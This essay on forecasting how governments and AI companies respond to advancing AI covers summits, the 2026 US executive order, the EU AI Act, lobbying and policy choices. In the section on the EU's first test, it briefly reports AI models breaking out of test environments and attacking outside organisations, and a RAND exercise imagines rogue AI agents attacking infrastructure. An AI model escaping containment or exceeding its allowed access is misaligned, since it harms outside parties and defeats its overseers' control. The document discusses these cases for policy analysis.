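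*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a US government that reacts within months but is still late, because AI research has sped up so much. Chinese spies steal a model from a fictional American company in early 2027, and the White House tightens security. In October a whistleblower's leak causes a public outcry, and officials join a committee to oversee the company. By then AI systems do most of the company's research, and the committee has to choose quickly between slowing down and racing ahead. Security agencies know more than the public but less than the company, and fear of China makes any pause look dangerous. Elections barely matter, because the decisive events fit within one presidential term.

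The forecast of sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compared the threat of sabotage to nuclear deterrence. Each great power would refrain from racing to build superintelligence because its rivals would disrupt the attempt. This requires very capable intelligence services, since each state must see what its rivals are doing and be able to stop them before they gain a decisive advantage. Each threat must also stay believable when a new leader takes office. Barnett and Scher point out that a laboratory's security must be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in a rival state.

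A halt would require leaders to agree that the danger outweighs the advantage of winning, and security agencies to check that others were complying. The agreement would also have to survive changes of government better than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. Barnett and Scher accepted in 2025 that the political will was missing. They asked governments to first build the means to stop AI development, which they call an off switch, and decide later whether to use it.

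### The swing from 2023 to 2025

In early 2023 the British government planned to regulate AI lightly, through existing regulators. Within months Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety, which met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute. Two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests.

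Official interest in safety fell as models improved, though anyone extrapolating from those months would have expected binding rules to follow. At the next big summit in Paris, in February 2025, the French hosts emphasized "action", and President Macron promoted 109 billion euros of planned investment in French AI. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, which was largely about inclusive and sustainable AI. That same week, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The new Labour government had promised in July 2024 to work on a law for the most powerful models, but it had not yet introduced one.

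The American election explains part of the swing, since President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, but France had already chosen a different emphasis for its summit. Rivalry probably mattered as well. Three weeks before Paris, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that performed almost as well as the best American ones, and many officials took this as a reason to speed up. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives a simpler reason for officials' reluctance in these years, which is that AI still looked to most of them like an ordinary consumer technology and its worst effects had not appeared. That helps explain why they did little in 2025, but not why they had shown more concern in 2023, when AI could do less. In 2023 ChatGPT was new, hundreds of prominent scientists and executives had just warned of extinction, and Sunak wanted a leading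 role for Britain. By 2025 people had got used to chatbots and no disaster had followed.

### The American order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by early June the company had credited the model with finding thousands of these flaws. The White House was already working on AI and cybersecurity, and the model sped up that work. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei that month, and that the administration pressed for more federal agencies to use the model to look for vulnerabilities in their own networks.

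Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it, but the executive order they drafted was much weaker. Both the May draft and the final text rule out compulsory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports. Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. The draft had given the government up to 90 days of access to a model before it went to other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed version allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis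 by a Washington lobbying firm.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Companies can then choose to give the government early access. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to design the scheme. The scheme covers only hacking, so a model that deceived its developers or could help someone make a biological virus would not qualify unless it was also very good at hacking.

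Mondaq calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had resisted almost anything that might slow AI down. The departure was narrow. The administration saw a particular threat to banks, power companies and its own networks, and responded through the agencies that already dealt with it. It had not adopted the worries of 2023. Amodei welcomed the order but worried that early government actions of this kind were at least a year behind the technology. His company was promoting its own bill, which would have gone further.

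### The EU's law and its first test

The European Commission reacted to Mythos at about the same speed. The day before Trump signed his order, it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to the model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act on such models did not begin until 2 August, so it had to negotiate for access, much as the Americans did.

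Events that summer gave the law its first serious test. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

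The European Commission may struggle to show that the AI Act applies, because the Act exempts research and both companies were testing their models when the attacks happened. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disputed the law's reach. Lawmakers designed the exemption before AI agents could break out of a test and attack a stranger's computers, which shows how an early law can leave out a danger that nobody had seen yet. Even so, the Commission could ask questions within months without a new law, and the US government had no comparable power.

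None of the four scenarios in MIRI's agenda gives a large role to an EU regulator. Most well-known forecasts are about the US and Chinese governments, so an advocate in Europe who relied on them would overlook the EU, the most powerful regulator of AI companies outside those two countries.

### How long the responses took

| Trigger | Response | Delay | Did it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 11 months | Yes, to report |
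| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 11 months | No |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | EU access agreement, announced 1 June | 1 to 2 months | Only by agreement |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | US executive order, 2 June | 1 to 2 months | No |
| Hugging Face attack, disclosed July 2026 | US Senate hearing, 30 September | 2 to 3 months | No |
| Hugging Face attack, disclosed July 2026 | EU requests for information, October | About 3 months | Under an existing law |
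| Hugging Face attack, disclosed July 2026 | Formal EU investigations, if they open | 5 to 6 months | Under an existing law |

Governments responded much faster in 2026 than in 2023, though an executive order takes less work than a summit of 28 countries. Few of the quick responses imposed new duties. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), for example, recounts how Kokotajlo used the Senate hearing to call for more transparency and for limits on the computing power that companies use to automate AI research, but a hearing doesn't change the law. Binding rules take far longer, as the AI Act showed.

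The table also understates how long governments take to respond, because it includes only triggers that produced a response. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The next month President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. He didn't sign an order on frontier models until June 2026, after a different trigger. An advocate would have to list every incident that might have moved a government, including those that led to no response, to estimate the delay fairly.

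It is also hard to say when a delay begins. The order came two months after Mythos, but officials could move that quickly because the White House already had a plan on AI and cybersecurity under way.

### What exercises with officials show

Real triggers are rare, so researchers also invent them for tabletop exercises, in which people play ministers or company heads and respond to a fictional crisis over a few hours. *Intelligence Rising* is one of the longest-running AI exercises. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams played the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent, and each turn covered about two years.

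In the games, government teams usually reacted to the last generation of AI. Some were still debating misinformation and data rules while companies were automating large parts of the economy. American teams spent much of their time on elections, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted earlier agreements. Governments that tried to take control of companies mostly did so late in the game. In the United States, this tended to be a partnership that left the company with the final say over deployment. Few games produced an agreement to slow down, and when one did, at least one side usually cheated.

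Much of this resembles what has happened since, but the designers built some of it into the rules. When an American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitators made it pass an extra test to represent opposition in Congress or the courts, which helps explain why nationalisation was harder in the American games. The same three people designed the game, ran it and interpreted the results, and most players were young, well-educated and well-off Europeans and North Americans. The facilitators also found that even American players were bad at switching between playing presidents of different parties, which weakens the finding about elections.

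RAND, an American research institute, has run many shorter exercises, most of them with a single team playing the president's national security advisers. By October 2025 it had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Rich Girven, who works on the project. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which players are told that a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading.

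The players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for war, perhaps over Taiwan, if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to shut down networks if the AI had acted alone. They could hardly do both. They agreed on some measures that would make sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over. An advocate can prepare such measures before anyone knows what the crisis will be.

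*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game in which players learned that China was spending $200 billion to reach AGI within a year, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government support. Players who mainly feared falling behind recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who mainly feared the technology were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Because the same news led to opposite advice, a forecast based only on the triggering event will often get the response wrong.

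*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that put 15 to 20 senior officials at a time through a similar crisis. Criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had funded the company that made it. Officials had no agreed threshold for a national emergency, so they spent time arguing about whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the company's own account of the risks, and acting against the company would have meant admitting a failure of their own. In the second half, a rival model appeared that anyone could download, and officials lost most of their influence over the problem.

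These exercises are good at finding what officials will need but don't have. Players in the American and European games wanted independent ways to check what a model could do, and the June 2026 order set up classified tests for one kind of ability. The games are much weaker evidence of how likely a given response is. RAND's designers started from the view that American policy on AGI will develop mainly through crises, so every game begins with one, and the results can't show whether governments would act without one. Players also choose from prepared options and don't risk losing an election or a donor over the result.

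Who plays also matters. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts. A finding that "participants" favoured some measure may therefore mostly reflect what think-tank researchers would do in office. The European exercises were full of senior officials, so they are a better guide to how governments think, but they still don't show what leaders would dare to do.

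### Which forecasts have held up

The simple forecast that governments would take AI more seriously as it became more capable was wrong about 2023 to 2025. The opposite forecast, that the Paris summit had ended official interest in AI safety, was also wrong. Sixteen months after the Trump administration criticized hand-wringing about safety at the summit, it was asking to see dangerous models early. It changed its position because one model had a specific ability that threatened things officials were already responsible for protecting. General warnings about AGI seem to have influenced the administration much less.

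Light-touch federal oversight has lasted longer than you might expect from Barnett and Scher's argument, even though AI now clearly matters to national security. But it is changing in line with the prediction of soft nationalisation, with the NSA testing models and deciding which ones deserve attention. Companies still decide when to release the models, and the further commitments they made to the White House in September 2026 were also voluntary. By the test in the table, soft nationalisation has at most begun.

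The government project that Aschenbrenner predicted still has time to appear. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI for science, with an order that compared its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. Counting it as the predicted project is too generous, because it didn't put the government in charge of any AI company. *AI 2027* was too pessimistic about when the White House would start to act. The White House did so in 2026 in response to a public announcement, without a theft or a whistleblower. The scenario may still be right that officials will get real control too late.

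Governments have not agreed to a halt. There is no public sign that a great power has sabotaged a rival's AI project, but a state that did so would probably keep it secret. Advocates should be slow to count this forecast as a success or a failure.

Competition has weakened safety measures in both periods. It helped turn the Paris summit towards investment, and in 2026 it helped cut the proposed 90 days of early access to 30. The first American response to any new danger will probably be quick, voluntary and narrower than its first draft, and the European response slower but backed by law.

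Amodei expects that serious biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks. If a company announces in 2027 that its model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the last three years suggest that the White House will extend its access scheme to biology within about three months but still not require a licence. If the White House does nothing for six months, or if Congress quickly gives an agency the power to block releases, then the last three years were a poor guide.

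## Predicting what AI companies will do, and engaging them

Government responses to AI in 2026 depended heavily on AI companies. An announcement by Anthropic sped up the American order of June, the order's testing scheme is voluntary for companies, and the public learned of that summer's hacking incidents because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them. AI regulation mainly applies to AI companies, but they also supply much of the evidence, expertise and draft wording behind it. Advocates therefore have to predict both how the companies will develop their models and what they will ask of regulators.

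### How companies shape the rules

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. People often use the term more loosely, for any corporate influence they dislike. Under the paper's definition, a harmful law that companies had no part in is not capture, and neither is a useful law that they lobbied for. In the classic version, which the economist George Stigler described in 1971, established firms want strict rules because newcomers can't afford to follow them.

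In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most didn't think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that protect the biggest firms.

Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the interviews. A company can do this by warning that regulation would help China win, or by publishing its own safety policy that later becomes the starting point for a law. Direct advocacy, which came up in 13, includes private meetings, dinners and the work of trade associations. One congressional staffer said these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

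Experts raised research funding in ten interviews. Academics who study large models often need a company's computers, and a company can promote scholars who already agree with it. Experts raised control of information in nine interviews. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A former congressional staffer added that companies like to argue about technical details because officials can't match them there. These counts show how many experts mentioned a channel of influence, but not how much it changed policy.

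In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for similar methods in news coverage of global AI events and identified 27 patterns. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* likens the companies' techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News stories are a good record of what companies do in public, but they probably miss much of what Wei's interviewees described.

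Some of the 2024 findings are already out of date. Experts in only four interviews considered donations an important channel, but AI groups have since spent tens of millions of dollars on a single election. One expert thought that AI developers weren't yet using regulation to keep out competitors because they hadn't turned their models into a successful business. But by July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both pressing for closer scrutiny of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei argues that a developer can't withdraw such a model or repair its safeguards after release. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say this scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. Both sides could be right about the facts, since one rule can remove both a real danger and a competitor, but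 under Wei's definition the rule is capture only if the public ends up worse off.

### Who gets meetings, and who spends money

Industry dominated both the European Commission's and the European Parliament's meetings on AI in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Of the Commission's 97 meetings, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. Members of the Parliament registered 277 meetings, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Meetings peaked in March, when the two members leading work on the AI Act proposed to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Parliament later settled on lighter duties. The Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, attributes the change to lobbying, but some members had their own objections. Axel Voss, for example, thought the proposal would cover many activities that were not risky.

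The papers that companies sent to European governments are better evidence than the number of meetings. Meta supplied a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles. Microsoft asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Three years later, lawyers were arguing over whether the Act covered models that had attacked outsiders during testing. Microsoft's request doesn't prove that it caused the Act's research exemption, but anyone who read it in 2023 could have seen that models not yet on the market were a gap to worry about. Civil society's access has not improved much since. Its share of the new Commission's meetings on all subjects was 16%, according to Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?*.

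In Britain, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to late 2025. The science and technology department held 314 of them, and there they found 8.7 industry voices for every voice from outside the industry. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a campaign against superintelligence, and were arguing for funding it, a conflict of interest they disclose. Ministers' descriptions of their meetings averaged only 11 words in late 2025, according to Transparency International UK, so it is hard to tell a talk about safety rules from one about a data centre. The official register of lobbyists covers only those who work for consultancies, at most 4% of all lobbyists.

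American companies have to disclose their spending on federal lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same months, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

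Election spending is far larger. AI super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns, spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited by Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The money comes from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

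Neither network has achieved much with its spending. In a New York primary in June, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most of the Republicans whom either network backed lost too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money may still influence Congress, because politicians who fear a donor may vote differently even if the candidates it backs rarely win. In 2023, Andreessen's firm promised to fund candidates who shared its views, and one of Wei's interviewees said that many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

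### Anthropic's path from transparency to a draft bill

Anthropic's public statements let us compare what a company says about the danger with the law it proposes. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company suspected AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but didn't know what form the risk would take or how to test for it. A detailed law could have created paperwork while missing the danger. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws such as California's, hoping that the evidence they produced would later support more precise rules.

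By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough for binding rules. His essay proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Developers would have to put frontier models through tests and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of any model that fell short of high safety standards.

The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October was much more cautious. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the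 Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the evaluators wouldn't need a licence, the government would have to make its case to a court, and the bill would override some state laws.

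The draft reverses the burden of proof in Amodei's comparison with aircraft. An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of plane until the manufacturer has shown the FAA that it is safe. Under the draft, a company could release a model unless the government showed that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft's figures of 50 people and $1 billion resemble those in California's law, but they limit when officials may act, whereas California's help define the dangers a company must plan for.

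Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now, and that passing it could use up the best chance in years for a stronger law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected to circulating the bill at all. He argued that lawmakers will treat a company's draft as what it is asking for, so any compromise will start from there.

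Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wants, partly because the company's ideas about pacing AI development were too new to put into legal language. Anthropic also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

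The power to block a release was central to Amodei's June proposal, so the draft's incompleteness doesn't explain why it makes that power so narrow. Anthropic may have wanted something this Congress could pass, or it may have preferred a rule that would seldom affect its own products. The revised text should help show which. If it lets an agency hold back a model that fails a safety test, without having to go to court first, the June proposal was the better guide to what the company wants.

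### How OpenAI, Google and Meta differ

In 2016, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was much too early to regulate AI. He now wants a standards body that the industry funds and the federal government oversees. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares his plan to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Companies would at first submit models for review voluntarily, but passing could later become a condition of selling them. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers a US-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

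OpenAI also published a proposal for American law in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the proposal gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure danger or who would assess it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg sees a different problem, a future that a few companies and governments control, and presents widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

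The lobbying figures for the first half of the year come from the Financial Times, via Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Meta's figure covers a later, shorter period.

| Company | What its leaders ask for | US federal lobbying in 2026 | What it or its leaders have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A federal agency that can block a release | $3.5 million, January to June | Circulated a draft that made blocking hard |
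| OpenAI | A US-led international body, and federal law that overrides the states' | $2.2 million, January to June | Its president funds candidates who favour light rules |
| Google | A standards body paid for by industry | About $6.5 million, January to June | Asked the EU in 2023 to cover only the most capable models in high-risk uses |
| Meta | Wide access to advanced AI | $5.9 million, July to September | Refused to sign the EU's voluntary code in 2025 |

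Brockman's donations are his own, so they are weaker evidence about OpenAI than its lobbying would be. Companies are generally most likely to support rules they already follow. The former congressional staffer Wei interviewed said that large firms may want the law to require their existing practices, because they would avoid new costs while their competitors had to catch up.

If that is right, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will accept compulsory testing by outsiders well before they accept an agency that can block a model's release, and Meta will resist limits on who may have a model. This forecast would be wrong if one of the first three lobbied Congress in 2027 to let an agency delay that company's next model without a court order.

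### What companies will agree to, and for how long

Early engagement can get companies to publish safety commitments, give outside testers access, report incidents and protect staff who speak up. Access for testers has lasted fairly well. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute test their models before release, and the arrangement continued after the change of president in January 2025. The companies give up little by allowing the tests, and they learn about flaws they would otherwise have to find themselves.

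Companies have also disclosed some embarrassing incidents, including the attacks of summer 2026, but outsiders can't tell how many others they kept quiet. This is a good reason to make reporting a legal duty rather than a promise, as several American states have done. Companies can strengthen protections for staff quickly. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned, and the company dropped the terms within days. Removing such terms is a good early request because contracts are easy to change.

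Companies have been less reliable when a promise required them to give something up:

| Promise | Made | Ended | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: not to build AI for weapons | June 2018 | February 2025 | 6 years 8 months |
| Anthropic: to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models | September 2023 | February 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
| OpenAI: to give a fifth of its computing power to a team working on control of superintelligence | July 2023 | May 2024, when it dissolved the team | 10 months |

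The table includes only promises that ended, so it can't show how long such promises last on average. But Anthropic's example should worry anyone who relies on voluntary commitments, because the company has made safety so central to its public identity. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited the decision in a statement that the Center for AI Safety organised that November, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

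In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Anthropic's argument for a coordinated slowdown, which helps explain why the company would not want to pause alone. Anthropic said a slowdown might let the "least cautious" laboratories catch up unless AI laboratories around the world could check that their rivals had stopped.

A company will probably keep a promise as long as breaking it would cost more than keeping it. Suppose a three-month pause would have cost a company $100 million in 2023 and $10 billion in 2026, while breaking a promise to pause would have cost $1 billion in lost trust and departing staff in either year. The company would keep its promise in 2023 and break it in 2026, even if its leaders were just as worried about AI. These numbers are invented, but the cost of pausing has grown. In 2026, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could be nearly $1 trillion.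 A pause costs most when models are most capable, which is also when it is most likely to be needed.

The promise may still have done some good while it lasted. To keep it, Anthropic had to write down which abilities it considered dangerous and test for them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. Those policies gave lawmakers something concrete to work from. Advocates benefited if they used that time to get similar duties into law, instead of assuming the promise made a law unnecessary and ending up with neither.

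A company can also pause without having promised to. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had halted development over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once people take the stakes seriously. The article describes executives asking governments and rivals for restraint because they don't think they can safely slow the race alone.

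In July both companies endorsed a petition asking the US government to find a way to slow AI development if it becomes too rapid, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI, Anthropic Ask U.S. Government to 'Deliberately Pace' AI Development*. The endorsement is weak evidence that they would stop, because they had to give up nothing until a government acted. An advocate can make it more useful by asking each company to state in advance its conditions for stopping, including which rivals would also have to stop, who would check, and how soon it would follow. Conditions can also weaken a commitment, as when OpenAI reserved the right in April 2025 to loosen its own safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

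### When to go through someone else

It is often better to approach employees than executives when the decision is the company's to make and it can't easily replace the employees who are asking. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyse military drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and made its promise about weapons, which lasted longer than the others in the table. More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed the July 2026 petition. It is unclear how far they were leading their employers, since Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the text.

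Staff can also reach politicians whom campaigners can't. When an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly in September, lawmakers who rarely join debates about AI were among those who called for new rules, Rozen reported for Reuters.

But employees don't always favour more oversight. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, which he did within days. Many of them held shares, so they had a financial interest in the company's success. A stock market listing could strengthen that interest, though it would also let worried employees sell their shares and leave.

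Investors are most useful for getting a company to disclose information. OpenAI and Anthropic have both confidentially filed to go public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. A company going public in the United States must describe its main risks to buyers of its shares, who can sue if it misleads them. The months around a listing are therefore a good time to ask how a company would respond if it lost control of a model or a regulator blocked one. Few investors will ask for a pause, because they want growth, and at Meta they couldn't force one because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

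Insurers can impose safety conditions without a new law, but only where they can estimate losses. In the nineteenth century, American insurers inspected steam boilers before covering them, and boilers exploded often enough for the insurers to learn which ones were dangerous. But private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage from a nuclear reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and promised public money for losses beyond the private cover. Insurance for AI will probably work better for faulty medical advice or a hacked customer database than for a model that escapes its developer's control.

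Standards bodies matter most after a law passes, when somebody has to fill in the details. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* complains that negotiators weakened most of the AI Act's binding duties on general-purpose models in December 2023 and left important safeguards to a voluntary code of practice. It also says that officials sidelined civil society during the drafting of the code. One of Wei's interviewees suspected some companies of deliberately delaying the work of standards bodies. Following that work means attending technical meetings for years, which companies can easily afford. A small advocacy group may have more influence by paying an engineer to sit on the right committee than by publishing another open letter.

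## Choosing what to ask for while evidence is incomplete

When lawmakers want wording for an AI law, companies already have drafts to offer. Advocates need requests of their own, and have to write them before anyone knows when AGI will arrive or what it will be able to do. A good request imposes little burden if AGI comes late, helps a lot if it comes soon, and is easy to undo if it turns out to be a mistake, but few requests meet all three criteria.

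### Three kinds of ask

Some requests build information and capacity by giving officials reports, staff or testing equipment, but companies can still train and release models as they like. Conditional rules go further. A legislature passes one now, but it takes effect only at a stated trigger, such as a test showing that a model can help make a biological weapon. Prohibitions apply from the start.

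| Kind of ask | Example | Cost if AGI comes late | Value if AGI comes soon | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and capacity | A government institute that tests models | Low: salaries and some paperwork | Moderate: officials know more but may be unable to act | Easy: a budget can shrink in a year |
| Conditional rule | An agency may delay a model that fails a weapons test | Low: mostly the cost of testing | High, if the test works and officials enforce the result | Moderate: harder once the trigger has been met |
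| Prohibition | No training runs above a set size | High: medicines and growth that never come | Very high, if rivals also stop | Hard: usually takes a new law |

To compare them, let *p* be the chance that AGI comes soon, *b* the benefit of a measure if it does, and *c* the cost if it doesn't. The measure is better than doing nothing when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

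The numbers below are invented.

| Ask | Benefit if soon | Cost if late | Better than nothing if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Conditional rule | 30 | 2 | 6% |
| Conditional rule whose test misses half of dangerous models | 15 | 2 | 12% |
| Ban | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Ban that lapses after two years | 100 | 20 | 17% |

An advocate who puts *p* at 20% should ask for the institute and the conditional rule, but not the permanent ban. Once *p* is above about 58%, the ban does better than even a conditional rule with a perfect test. So someone who wants a ban may weigh costs and benefits the same way as everyone else, but think AGI is closer. A ban that expires after two years is much easier to justify, though it keeps its full value only if AGI arrives within that time or legislators renew the ban.

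### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest case for starting with information and capacity. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, and argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on being ready to regulate. Winter and Bullock's draft rested on five assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, within about ten years.
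2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
3. Nobody can say with much confidence how it will develop or how best to govern it.
4. It will have military as well as civilian uses, so governments will have to oversee it eventually.
5. Building capable institutions takes years, so waiting for certainty may leave too little time.

The version the institute published in April 2026 drops the second assumption, so people who expect AI to do more harm than good can accept the argument more easily. But the argument is still optimistic. When Winter and Bullock reject the precautionary principle, which would make developers prove that AI is safe before building it, they rely on the observation that new technologies have usually done good in the long run.

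The fifth assumption is a problem for the plan, because an agency founded in 2027 may not be ready if AGI is only a few years away. An advocate who thinks AGI is close should probably ask to increase funding for an existing testing institute before asking for a new regulator.

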